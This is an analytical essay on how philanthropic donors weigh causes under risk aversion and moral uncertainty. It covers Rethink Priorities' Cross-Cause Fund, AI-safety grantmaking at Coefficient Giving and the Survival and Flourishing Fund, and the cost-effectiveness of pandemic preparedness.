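Other donors care most about the difference their own money makes. They dislike achieving nothing and dislike doing harm even more. The AI programme has a 99.985% chance of achieving nothing. If the donor also gives harm five times the weight of benefit, the expected harm becomes 1 million and cancels the whole benefit. The donor then prefers bed nets, because they are very likely to help someone and unlikely to hurt anyone.

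Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. The figures for the AI programme might be the average of two equally plausible estimates. In the optimistic estimate, the programme has a 0.02% chance of success and cannot backfire, so it saves 1.6 million people in expectation. In the pessimistic one, success and backfiring each have a 0.005% chance, so the expected benefit is zero. A donor who distrusts uncertain odds might put 90% of the weight on the pessimistic estimate, which cuts the expected benefit to 160,000 lives. Ambiguity aversion therefore favours causes with better evidence, usually global health.

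| Attitude | AI safety | Bed nets | Favoured option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected lives saved | 800,000 | 200,000 | AI safety |
| Avoid the worst (deaths in a catastrophe count double) | 1,600,000 | 200,000 | AI safety |
| Make a difference (harm counts five times) | 0 | 200,000 | Bed nets |
| Avoid uncertain odds (90% weight on the pessimistic estimate) | 160,000 | 200,000 | Bed nets |

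The results depend on how strong the attitude is as well as its kind. If harm counted only three times as much as benefit, the AI programme would score 400,000 and still beat nets. A donor averse to uncertain odds would also choose the programme if they gave the pessimistic estimate a weight below 87.5%.

In the comments on Rethink Priorities' launch of its fund (2026), Vasco Grilo quotes a finding from the organization's earlier research that corporate campaigns to free hens from cages were cost-effective under nearly all the reasonable types and levels of risk aversion it considered. These campaigns help many animals with fairly predictable results, but the donor still takes a risk that hens don't matter morally. The current model handles this risk separately from the question of how much hens matter. Helping a chicken that has a 50% chance of feeling pain as much as a person does is a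 gamble, while helping one that certainly feels half as much pain has the same expected value without the gamble.

Giving weight to the far future can also weaken the case for funding AI safety. Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities points out that a very risk-averse donor who gives even 1% weight to effects after 500 years might refuse to fund some catastrophic-risk work. A grant that accidentally raised the risk of extinction could do permanent harm, and a longer future makes that harm larger.

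### A parliament of moral theories

Many donors find several of these attitudes plausible. Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool represents each worldview as a delegation in an imaginary parliament, with more delegates for more plausible worldviews. The tool evaluates the available projects by each worldview's standards, then divides the budget using a rule that the user picks.

Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* separates democratic rules, such as voting and bargaining, from other rules, such as "My Favorite Theory", which follows only the worldview the donor finds most plausible. The choice of rule can matter as much as the delegates' opinions. In one hypothetical case, three delegates with equal weight have $100 million to spend.

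| Delegate | Points per $1 million for AI safety | Points per $1 million for global health |
|---|---|---|
| Longtermist | 100 | 0 |
| Present-focused | 1 | 2 |
| Very risk-averse | 0 | 1 |

A majority vote gives everything to global health, because two of the three delegates prefer it. A rule called maximising expected choiceworthiness averages the scores instead and gives everything to AI safety, which averages about 34 points per $1 million, compared with 1 for global health.

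Nash bargaining leads to a compromise. It picks the split that gives the highest product when the delegates' gains are multiplied together, with each gain measured against what that delegate would have without a deal. If the alternative is that nobody spends anything, the best split is about $42 million for AI safety and $58 million for global health:

4,200 × 158 × 58 ≈ 38.5 million.

An even split gives 5,000 × 150 × 50 = 37.5 million. Giving either cause the whole budget leaves one delegate with nothing, so the product is zero.

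Multiplying all the longtermist's scores by a million wouldn't change the bargain, because it would multiply every possible product by the same amount. This is the rule's main attraction for donors who worry about fanaticism. But with averaging, AI safety gets all the money if the longtermist scores it above 2, so the result depends on how the donor converts one theory's points into another's.

Bargaining requires an assumption about what happens if talks fail. If each delegate would instead control a third of the money when talks fail, the longtermist would spend $33 million on AI safety and the others would spend $67 million on health. Any other split would make at least one delegate worse off, so the delegates would keep this one, and AI safety would get $33 million rather than $42 million.

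In a forum discussion of the tool, Rethink Priorities agreed that a donor who is certain of one worldview does not need a moral parliament. But it questioned whether such certainty is justified, and suggested that the tool could still help people who have to coordinate with others.

### The Cross-Cause Fund

On 20 May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched its Cross-Cause Fund, which Moore calls the first of its kind. The fund pools donations and passes them to eight other funds: two for global health (GiveWell's All Grants Fund and the Lead Exposure Action Fund), three for animals, and one each for AI, nuclear weapons and biosecurity.

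To set the split, the staff estimate how much good each fund would do with more money and how quickly its returns diminish. At launch they scored the funds under 14 worldviews, which differ in their moral weights, their attitude to risk and the weight they give the future. Five of the 14, with 30% of the credence, gave no weight to anything more than a century away. The model then allocated an imaginary $200 million in steps of $2 million, lowering a fund's score each time it received money. It repeated this under nine rules for combining worldviews, reduced to six by November, and took a weighted average of the results.

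According to comments on the announcement, animal welfare's share was 46% in May. In August, another commenter put it at 2.5 times the share for human welfare, with about a third of the fund going to AI risk. If the split stayed the same between May and August, global health would get about 18% and catastrophic risks about 36%.

| Cause | Cross-Cause Fund (approximate) | Movement's giving in 2025, on Moore's estimate |
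|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | 46% | 10% |
| Catastrophic risks | 36% | 30% |
| Global health | 18% | 50% |

The columns are not directly comparable because Rethink Priorities recommends how to spend extra money, given what other funders already pay for. If donors added $200 million to the roughly $2 billion the movement gave in 2025 and followed the fund's split, the animal share of the total would rise only from 10% to about 13%.

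Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* attributes the large animal share to the number of animals, the low cost of helping each one, and effects that are easier to observe than a reduction in catastrophic risk. AI doesn't get the whole budget because much of the work is speculative, and even a little risk aversion or doubt about the far future favours spreading the money. Global health can absorb more money than animal welfare before its returns fall, so its share should grow with the budget.

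The fund distributed just over $700,000 in its first round (Webster, *Cross-Cause Fund*), about 0.35% of the budget that the model assumes. So little money would barely reduce the returns in any of the eight funds. Rethink Priorities treats each gift as part of a much larger pool and asks how that pool should be divided.

### What outsiders can check

Some of the inputs are close to guesses. At launch, the model cut the value of all work outside AI safety by 40%, because an AI catastrophe or rapid change might make that work pointless. Marcus Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, said he reached the figure by informally asking several people, including some at AI companies, and adding his own judgement.

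This number mattered less than one might expect. Davis reported that raising the cut to 90% moved little extra money to AI and reduced the total for catastrophic risks, probably because the cut also applied to biosecurity and nuclear weapons. Making other causes less effective doesn't make work with a small chance of success more attractive under a cautious worldview. This is good evidence that donors can use an explicit model to learn which disagreements to worry about. By November the staff had replaced the general cut with a separate multiplier for each fund, which can be above 1 if AI would make the fund's work more effective.

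Other guesses affect the allocation more. Small changes in how the staff divide the total risk of extinction between AI, pandemics and nuclear war can shift large parts of it. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* therefore expresses less confidence in the split among catastrophic-risk funds than in the rest. The animal share is sensitive to the weights for invertebrates. In Donor Compass, a public quiz that runs the model on a user's own answers, the lowest option above zero gives a shrimp 0.1% of a person's weight. Grilo noted that weighting by neuron count would make this figure a thousand times lower. Users can enter such a figure in the advanced version, but they cannot test by experiment whether it is right.

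The staff also have to decide which effects to leave out. Grilo argued that hen campaigns change how much land farmers use for feed, and that the effects on soil ants and termites might outweigh the benefit to hens. Duffy replied that nobody knows the size or direction of those effects well enough to model them. Nick Laing, another commenter, thought effects 500 years away were just as unknowable, so he would leave out both.

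Duffy answered that researchers already have ways to model extinction risk and generally agree that extinction would be bad. But she conceded that the model's assumption of a time of perils, which favours work on catastrophic risks, may be wrong.

Laing's larger concern was that the research team leaned towards animals and catastrophic risks, and that this could affect the many judgements the model requires. Davis replied that no effective altruist organisation is unbiased on this question, that the project's leader had started out in global health research, and that critics should point to particular inputs they think are wrong. Rethink Priorities discloses that it has received grants from the organisations behind most of the eight funds, but says it chose the funds and estimated their value independently.

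Publishing the inputs has led to one correction. A reader asked how Rethink Priorities had estimated how many hens a dollar helps. Duffy explained that the staff had started with a charity's own figure of 2 hens per dollar and multiplied it by 6 to 15 because campaigns bring change forward. They then cut the result by 70%, which she called "a rough guess", because the next dollar probably does less than past ones, and combined this with an outside estimate of 2 to 44. While checking, she found a typing error in the published range, which should have read 3.6 to 29 hens instead of 3.6 to 22.

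Openness is most useful for inputs like this one, where better records could eventually replace the guess. For the moral weight of a shrimp or the chance that a grant prevents extinction, it only lets donors see how the answer would change if they used different values. Even that is hard to see by changing one input at a time, because the inputs interact. Rethink Priorities said in May that it would soon publish a detailed sensitivity analysis, but it had not done so by mid-November. Davis would also like other groups to build their own models, so that donors could see how much of the result depends on one team's choices.

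## How AI safety grants are chosen at Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Fund passes its AI money to another fund, whose staff have to choose grants without the trials and death rates that guide GiveWell. Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also have to choose without this evidence. At Coefficient Giving, staff grantmakers investigate each proposal and recommend a sum. SFF, whose money comes from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, asks a temporary panel to score the applicants and uses software to turn the scores into grants.

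### What the money buys

Most of the money pays for technical research, evaluation, policy work and training. Technical researchers look for ways to make AI systems behave as intended, or to limit the damage when they don't. Evaluators measure what these systems can do. Policy groups develop rules and argue for them, and training programmes bring new people into the field. The examples below come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

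| Work | Grantee | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Redwood Research, which studies how to stay in control of AI systems that can't be trusted | More than $70 million over two years (Coefficient Giving) |
| Evaluation | Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI | $68 million over three years (Coefficient Giving) |
| Evaluation | METR, which tests how long a task AI systems can complete | $548,000 (SFF) |
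| Policy | AI Policy Institute | $1.6 million (SFF) |
| Training | MATS | $289,000 (SFF) |

Coefficient Giving makes grants on a much larger scale than SFF. A single grant it made to Epoch AI was about twice the size of SFF's entire 2025 round.

### Coefficient Giving's totals

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding" in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion within the year. Berger gives lower figures, $46 million for 2024 and $157 million for 2025, because he counts only the technical safety team. If his figures are part of the larger ones, the remainder was $122 million in 2024 and $194 million in 2025.

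| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | $46 million | $157 million |
| Security and field-building | $122 million | $194 million |
| Total | $168 million | $351 million |

On these figures, technical safety made up about 60% of the growth.

An outside tally from mid-2026 puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants for 2025 at about $400 million, higher than the $351 million figure. The tally adds up the published grants of two funds, so it probably includes some grants that have little to do with AI, as well as policy work, which the lower figure may leave out. It also misses unpublished grants. It includes only 226 grants across the two funds, although the technical team alone made more than 200.

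Moore's estimates imply that Coefficient Giving spent about $500 million on all catastrophic risks in 2025. Subtracting the $351 million and the $65 million for biosecurity leaves about $85 million, which could cover AI policy and smaller programmes such as forecasting. The three sets of figures are therefore roughly consistent.

The 2026 total is harder to interpret because a commitment can cover several years. The grants to Redwood and Epoch AI, for example, add up to at least $138 million but pay for about $58 million of work a year.

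The outside tally also covers other funders. Its figures for 2026 are forecasts, and some are simple extrapolations from the first half of the year.

| Funder | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
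| SFF | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |

Coefficient Giving supplied about three-quarters of the 2025 money in this table and would supply a little over half in 2026. The rows may overlap, since some funders pass money to others. Longview's $60 million is twice what Moore counted for it across all causes, presumably because the $60 million includes gifts donors made directly on Longview's advice.

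### Why giving rose so fast in 2026

In March 2026, Berger warned that Coefficient Giving's AI grants might not "increase dramatically" that year, though he hoped they would. Grantmakers were short of time, and some teams planned to spend it helping start new organisations. This takes much more work per dollar at first, but Berger thought it could bring results in 2027 and 2028.

As of May, Coefficient Giving expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures' money alone. In August it committed $352 million to technical safety, security and field-building, slightly more than it did in all of 2025.

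One of Coefficient Giving's two main reasons for hurrying is that its head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking now expects transformative AI sooner. She cites rapid technical progress, AI agents that write software, AI companies' growing revenue, and her own daily use of AI. She is uncertain about the timing and thinks most of the work would be worth doing even if transformative AI takes much longer.

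The other reason is that Coefficient Giving expects new donors to enter the field and wants organisations to be ready for them. Hiring and planning take time, so it values money given now more than money given in two years. A simpler reason, given in Berger's letter, is that Good Ventures was eager to give faster.

Coefficient Giving has also shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Larger grants ease the shortage of grantmakers too. The technical team gave away $157 million in 2025 through more than 200 grants, averaging under $800,000 each, while in 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for a single organisation.

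### Judging a grant without a measured outcome

That organisation is Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in June 2026. In Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026), Berger called the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet." Resolution works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. It wants to use AI to speed up theoretical research, and hopes to find either methods that deserve more confidence than today's or evidence of why the problem is hard.

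A grantmaker considering such a proposal needs a theory of change, an account of how, step by step, the money would reduce the risk. For Resolution, the research has to succeed, the companies building the most dangerous systems have to adopt it in time, and it has to prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much depends on these steps. At $5,000 per life, $160 million spent on bed nets would save 32,000 people. To save as many people alive today in expectation, the grant would have to lower the risk of extinction by one in 250,000. If the research has a 10% chance of success and companies then have a 10% chance of adopting it, adoption needs to cut the risk by only 0.04 percentage points. If each chance is 1%, adoption needs to cut the risk by 4 percentage points, which would be most of a total risk of 5%.

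Neither Coefficient Giving's September post nor Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* quantifies any of these steps. Grantmakers rely heavily on the applicants' track record instead. Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, was chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute and had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. According to Resolution, the institute's alignment team, some of whom joined him, had already run a £30 million research programme.

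Grantmakers can also compare a proposal with past grants. Coefficient Giving's staff have made hundreds of AI grants since 2015 and have seen which grantees hired well, finished their projects and influenced other researchers. This helps them judge whether a new grant meets their standard for funding, but they can't use it to work out how much risk any of the grants removes.

The terms of the Resolution grant reflect the same difficulty. Coefficient Giving promised $108 million outright and made the other $52 million depend on Resolution's hiring and computing needs. These conditions concern whether Resolution can use the money, which is easier to observe than whether its research makes AI safer.

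Resolution's grant was also confirmed quickly, six weeks after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving took only 12 days to approve an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, to set up an institute that encourages mathematicians to work on AI safety. Speed is valuable if transformative AI is close, but a shorter investigation gives staff less chance to find weaknesses in the case for a grant.

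### What MATS and OpenAI show about early grants

Coefficient Giving most likes to cite the training programme MATS as evidence of its judgement. When Coefficient Giving made its first grant to MATS, $250,000 in 2019, the programme was a side project of some students connected with a Stanford group on existential risk. The first cohort had five fellows, and MATS had no permanent full-time staff. It now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people and admits 4–7% of applicants. Berger, who discloses that his wife joined the MATS staff in December 2025, says that many of the most important grantees looked unremarkable at the start.

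MATS has grown, and a high share of its alumni work in AI safety. But it rejects more than nine in ten applicants, and those it accepts might have entered the field anyway. Comparing them with narrowly rejected applicants, as NunoSempere describes, would give a better estimate of the programme's effect. Berger also chose MATS as an example after it had succeeded, so it is weak evidence of how often small early grants succeed.

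An early grant can also help build something that increases the risk. In 2017, Tuna and Moskovitz gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit through their foundation, as Forbes India's *Change agents* recounts. OpenAI was then small and strongly emphasized safety. It has since grown and gained influence, but that doesn't show that the grant succeeded, because OpenAI is now one of the companies that safety researchers worry about most. Whether the grant made AI safer depends on what OpenAI would have done without it, and people in the movement still disagree about that.

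### How the S-process works

SFF deals with disagreement between evaluators more formally, using a method called the S-process (the S stands for "simulation"). Tallinn, Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka developed it.

1. Tallinn chooses the evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders. In 2025 there were twelve, six on a main track and three each on tracks concerned with fairness and freedom.
2. Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant, which shows how much good the next dollar would do at every level of funding. In the 2021 round, recommenders set the value of the first dollar, the point at which more money becomes useless, and the shape of the curve in between.
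3. The recommenders discuss the applicants over several meetings and revise their curves.
4. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, which show how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar.
5. The software uses Tallinn's curves to give each recommender a budget, then simulates them spending it in turns. In 2021 each turn was worth $1,000. The money goes to whichever applicant that recommender thinks would do the most good with it, given what the applicant has already received.
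6. Tallinn makes final adjustments. He doesn't have to follow the result.

Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, have $600,000 to divide among a policy group, a research lab and a training programme. They score each successive $100,000 as follows.

| | First $100,000 | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: policy group | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Ana: research lab | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Ana: training programme | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
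| Ben: policy group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben: research lab | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Ben: training programme | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

If the funder gives Ana and Ben $300,000 each, Ana spends all three of her $100,000 turns on the policy group. Ben spends his first two on the lab and his last on the training programme, because the money is worth 5 to him there and a third $100,000 for the lab would be worth only 4. The next table compares this result with two alternatives.

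| Method | Policy group | Research lab | Training programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns, with $300,000 each | $300,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Turns, with $400,000 for Ana and $200,000 for Ben | $400,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| Averaging the two sets of scores | $200,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 |

The policy group does better when the recommenders take turns because it needs only one enthusiast. If Ben thought it harmful and scored every instalment at −8, it would get nothing under averaging, but Ana would still give it $300,000 on her turns. SFF favours enthusiasm on purpose. This helps unusual projects that a committee would reject, but it also lets one person's mistake through more easily. In 2025, SFF recommended $667,000 for the company Ovelle Bio even though at least two recommenders publicly disowned the recommendation.

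SFF also includes an artificial recommender whose curves are the average of everyone's. It directed $3.6 million of the 2025 total.

The choice of recommenders, and the weight Tallinn gives each of them, can matter a great deal. In 2025 the three recommenders on the freedom track directed $14 million, the six on the main track $15 million, and the three on the fairness track $1.8 million. SFF had expected the freedom and fairness tracks to direct $2–4 million each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Karnofsky had advised donors against funding in 2012, was recommended for $1.6 million, all but $46,000 of it from the freedom track.

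Applicants can benefit from asking for more because of how the curves work. In 2021 the software's default curve was a straight line, with the value of each extra dollar falling steadily from the first useful dollar to the last. A charity that could use at most $200,000 was unlikely to get the full amount, because its last few dollars were rated almost worthless. If it made a plausible case for $400,000, the dollar after the first $200,000 was still rated half as valuable as the first. Recommenders could bend the curve to correct for this, but they did not always correct for it fully.

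### The 2025 result

SFF recommended $34.33 million in 2025, well above the $10–20 million it had forecast. About $9.7 million of this was matching pledges, which charities could claim only by raising money elsewhere. SFF introduced the pledges partly to make charities less dependent on a few funders. The research group FAR.AI, for example, had to raise about $2.9 million from others to claim its full pledge of $719,000. It was well placed to do so, since *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences among the group's other supporters.

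About 86% of the $34 million went to AI and about 7% to biosecurity. An outside analyst estimated these shares by looking at the websites of all 89 recommended organisations and assigning each to one or two causes based on its work over the past two years. Each share is the midpoint between a minimum, which counts only grants to organisations that clearly worked mainly on that cause, and a maximum, which counts the full grant to every organisation that worked on it at all. For AI, the range is 82% to 89%.

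The biosecurity share depends on very few grants. Its minimum, $2.254 million, is the total recommended for SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, and its parent organisation, SecureBio. If the recommenders had been less keen on those two, biosecurity would have received almost nothing.

These shares resulted from who applied to SFF, whom Tallinn chose as recommenders, and how the recommenders scored the applicants. Nobody at SFF set them in advance, whereas Open Philanthropy did set shares for its buckets. Tallinn's priorities still strongly influence the results, because he publishes guidance for each round and most of the causes he lists concern AI.

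### Can the field use the money?

For several years, donors to AI safety had more money than good projects. In SFF's 2021 round, every recommender would have returned a substantial part of the budget if they had controlled all of it. Mowshowitz, one of those recommenders, has served twice more since then and reports the opposite problem in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025). He found plenty of worthy applicants in 2024 and even more in 2025, many of which had grown beyond what SFF could fund. He didn't have time to investigate them all seriously, so he relied on rules of thumb.

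Coefficient Giving also says it is short of staff time, not projects. In spring 2026 it expected a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and thought that if a post went unfilled, the money would usually go unspent for another year. It extended the deadline for job applications because too few people had applied.

Critics point out that SFF hires people for a month or two, and they give millions of dollars to well-known groups that seem good and short of money. If that works, the critics argue, Coefficient Giving could do the same. Its staff reply that a group may have a funding gap because it wants other donors, because the work it would do with more money falls below Coefficient Giving's bar, or because nobody has had time to assess that work. They also spend much of their time finding founders for organisations that don't exist yet, which a temporary panel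 can't easily do. These answers are reasonable, but if some gaps remain because nobody has had time to look, the critics are right that some good projects are waiting for money.

Coefficient Giving is inviting founders to start ambitious AI safety organisations through *Project Tailwind*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, it offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, with more for exceptional teams.

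These organisations will need staff, and AI companies want many of the same people. Berger says some candidates for grantmaking jobs could earn millions of dollars a year in safety roles at AI companies, and that these candidates consider such roles about as useful as grantmaking. Coefficient Giving is considering higher pay and expects its grantees to do the same. Resolution already pays well above the usual rates for nonprofits and universities, but it can't match the shares that companies offer.

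Higher pay may attract people from outside the field, but it also means each dollar buys less work. If spending on salaries doubles while pay rises by half, staff numbers grow by only a third. New organisations can also take staff from existing ones. Resolution's founders came from the AI Security Institute and Timaeus, a nonprofit that SFF was funding in 2025, so the grant's effect depends on how much more these researchers achieve together, with more computing power, than they would have in their old jobs.

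Leicht argues in *The Flood* that only a handful of advocacy groups in Washington could make use of a large increase in funding, and that most of them share the same narrow set of tactics. Giving these groups much more money may provoke opponents and make politicians wary of AI safety as a whole. He wants donors to build a wider range of organisations first.

Funding could also fall as quickly as it rose. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, writes that future money for independent scrutiny of AI companies depends on the value of those companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how exposed the field is to a crash in their value, and suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn both have a lot of money invested in AI. After a crash, organisations that had expanded quickly would have to shrink. One commenter on his questions thought this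 might matter less than it seems, because money for AI safety would be worth much less if AI progress stalled.

Grants have clearly helped the field to grow, but there is very little evidence about how much they have reduced the risk of a catastrophe. If returns are logarithmic, raising annual commitments from $351 million to $1 billion cuts the value of the next dollar by about 65%. Coefficient Giving believes it has found better opportunities, but they would have to be nearly three times as good to keep the next dollar as valuable as it was in 2025.

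## Pandemic preparedness: why it is funded and how much it gets

The head of AI grantmaking at Coefficient Giving also oversees its grants for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. Pandemics, unlike AI catastrophes, have a long historical record. The 1918 flu killed more than 50 million people, and smallpox killed perhaps ten times as many over the 20th century. Donors can therefore support this work to save lives in the next few decades, to make human extinction less likely, or both.

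Donors who want to save lives soon tend to worry about natural outbreaks, which keep happening, and to favour vaccines and stronger health systems. Those who want to prevent extinction tend to worry more about pathogens engineered to be worse than anything in nature. Natural diseases are seldom both extremely deadly and extremely contagious, and researchers have confirmed only one case of disease wiping out a mammal species, a rat on Christmas Island. Toby Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics and 1 in 30 from engineered ones, figures that Thorstad (2023) examines in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*. On those estimates, natural pandemics account for about 0.3% of the combined risk.

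A vaccine against a known virus could save many lives in a natural outbreak, but an attacker could choose a pathogen that the vaccine doesn't cover. Masks, clean air and early detection are useful in both natural outbreaks and attacks.

### What a dollar buys

The first detailed attempt to put a price on this work came from Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. (Andrew Snyder-Beattie now runs Coefficient Giving's biosecurity programme.) They estimated the risk of extinction in three ways, and called the results rough guesses:

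- A survey of people at a 2008 Oxford conference on catastrophic risks. The median answers were a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100 and a 0.05% chance that a natural one would.
- A study of research that makes viruses more dangerous. It implied a 0.016% to 0.8% chance each year that such research would start a pandemic somewhere in the world. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that one in 10,000 of these pandemics would end in extinction or permanent collapse.
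- An extrapolation from past attacks and wars. In the data on terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, an attack that kills ten times as many people is about three times as rare. If that pattern continues, about 14 attacks in a million would kill more than 5 billion people. They assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that an attack on that scale would lead to extinction.

They then imagined a programme to bring every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards, at a cost of about $250 billion for a century. The World Bank had estimated that such standards would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that the programme would cut the risk of extinction by only 1%, because anyone trying to cause extinction would probably design a pathogen to defeat medical defences. If humanity survives, they expect 10 billion people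 to live on Earth for over a million years, which comes to about 10¹⁶ years of life. The cost is then

$250 billion ÷ (risk of extinction × 10¹⁶ × 1%).

If the risk is 2% per century, the programme saves an expected 2 trillion life-years, at about 13 cents each. The next table gives the cost per life-year for all three methods, with two less favourable versions.

| Basis of the risk estimate | Extinction risk per century | Future generations count fully | Future discounted by 5% a year | With Thorstad's corrections |
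|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.05%–2% | $0.13–$5 | $1,300–$52,000 | $250–$10,000 |
| Dangerous research | 0.00016%–0.008% | $31–$1,600 | $330,000–$16 million | $60,000–$3.1 million |
| Attacks and wars | 0.005%–0.014% | $18–$50 | $190,000–$500,000 | $35,000–$100,000 |

When future generations count fully, the estimated cost of saving a year of life ranges from 13 cents to $1,600. The whole range comes from the risk estimates, because Millett and Snyder-Beattie kept every other input fixed. Most of these costs are lower than those of the best global health programmes, which save a year of life for about $100, but none is lower with a 5% discount rate. At that rate, the survey-based costs would still look reasonable to a rich country's health service, which might pay up to $100,000 for a year of life.

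The corrections in the last column come from *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023), which makes the same objection as his *High risk, low reward*, that later risks limit the length of the future anyone can save. At a total risk of 20% per century, each cost rises about 2,000-fold. Thorstad's own range for the survey is $250 to $1,000, because his table starts from a risk of 0.5% where the original paper has 0.05%. At a total risk of 1% per century, the other two methods give costs between $1,800 and $150,000. Defenders of the original figures reply, as in the dispute over the time of perils, that a permanently high risk is a more contentious assumption than a future as long as that of a typical mammal species.

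The calculation also leaves out the lives that better health systems would save in ordinary pandemics. Suppose the century would otherwise bring one pandemic as deadly as the 1918 flu, and the programme has a 20% chance of preventing it. The next table compares that benefit with the reduction in extinction risk, assuming a population of 8 billion and 50 years of life gained for each flu death averted.

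| Benefit of the $250 billion programme | Lives saved among people alive at the time | Life-years saved, including future generations |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing a 1918-scale pandemic | 10 million | 500 million |
| Cutting extinction risk, if it is 2% | 1.6 million | 2 trillion |
| Cutting extinction risk, if it is 0.00016% | 130 | 160 million |

For a donor who counts only people alive at the time, most of the benefit comes from preventing ordinary pandemics, at $25,000 per life saved. That is about five times the cost of saving a life with bed nets. For a longtermist who accepts the 2% estimate of extinction risk, nearly all the benefit comes from preventing extinction. At the lowest risk estimate, however, even a longtermist should care more about ordinary pandemics.

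The probability of extinction matters a lot, and the evidence for it is weak. Thorstad finds little argument behind Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 and thinks most experts are sceptical of risks that high. He notes that the Soviet bioweapons programme, which employed 9,000 scientists at its height, apparently never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. A reader of his essay replied that biotechnology in 2085 may be much more dangerous than it is today, and nobody can have data on that yet.

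Advice to donors sometimes leaves out these disputes. Effective Altruism New Zealand, for example, quotes the 2017 range of $0.13 to $1,600 next to GiveWell's cost per life saved, though it calls the figures "highly speculative".

### Coefficient Giving's plan

Coefficient Giving committed $30 million to biosecurity in 2024 and $65 million in 2025. In spring 2026 it expected to commit more than $100 million that year, and by September it had committed more than $150 million.

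Its strategy starts from the difficulty of predicting which pathogen an attacker would use. There are too many to prepare a vaccine for each, but every pathogen has to enter the body, usually through the lungs. Berger lists four lines of defence that follow from this.

**Protective equipment.** The team is most interested in elastomeric respirators, reusable rubber or silicone masks with replaceable filters. A good one removes at least 99% of particles. If an infected person and a healthy person both wear masks that filter air in both directions, exposure falls by a factor of 100 × 100, or 10,000. The masks last over ten years in storage. The team thinks 30 million could protect America's essential workers for less than $500 million. That works out to about $17 each, but half-face models typically cost $20 to $80, so the plan depends on bulk buying or cheaper designs.

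People can't wear respirators while they eat or sleep, but filters, ultraviolet light and disinfectant vapours could make homes and workplaces safer. The team is also interested in instructions that would let ordinary people protect a building with materials they already have, though nobody has shown that this would work on a large scale.

Laboratories can detect a pathogen by sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage, without deciding in advance what to look for. This matters most for an infection that spreads widely before anyone falls seriously ill. If cases double every three days and a laboratory finds the pathogen when one person in a thousand has caught it, there is about a month left before it reaches most of the population.

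**Rapid countermeasures.** Vaccines and treatments would come last, once scientists have identified the pathogen. The other defences are meant to keep people alive and essential services running until these arrive.

In its *Request for Proposals* (2026), Coefficient Giving asked mainly for work on protective equipment and clean air, safeguards for risky technology, policy, and bringing people into the field. It put detection, medical countermeasures and germicidal ultraviolet light outside its core priorities and warned that such proposals were much less likely to be funded. A donor who mainly wants better vaccines for natural outbreaks would probably choose a different fund.

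Some of the policy work concerns mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that make up natural life. Scientists worry that immune systems might fail to recognise them and that they could spread through the environment as well as between people. Well-meaning researchers could create the danger by accident, so the main aim is to persuade scientists and governments not to build such organisms. Coefficient Giving has supported the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which works with scientists around the world on a response.

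Snyder-Beattie puts the risk of extinction from a biological catastrophe at 1–3% within our lifetimes. According to 80,000 Hours, his team thinks its plan could cut that risk by at least half, whereas he and Millett assumed a cut of 1% from better health systems. The team has suggested that widespread protection from the first three lines might cost less than $1 billion by the end of 2027. Even if it took $10 billion to halve a 1% risk, the plan would save an expected 40 million people alive today at $250 each, a twentieth of what it costs to save a life with bed nets.

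This is the best case donors could make without appealing to future generations, but both the size of the risk and the effect of the plan are judgements by people who run the programme. Parts of the plan are easier to check. Engineers can measure how well a respirator filters air, and a government can count how many it has stored, but neither check would show how likely the catastrophe is.

### Is the cause neglected?

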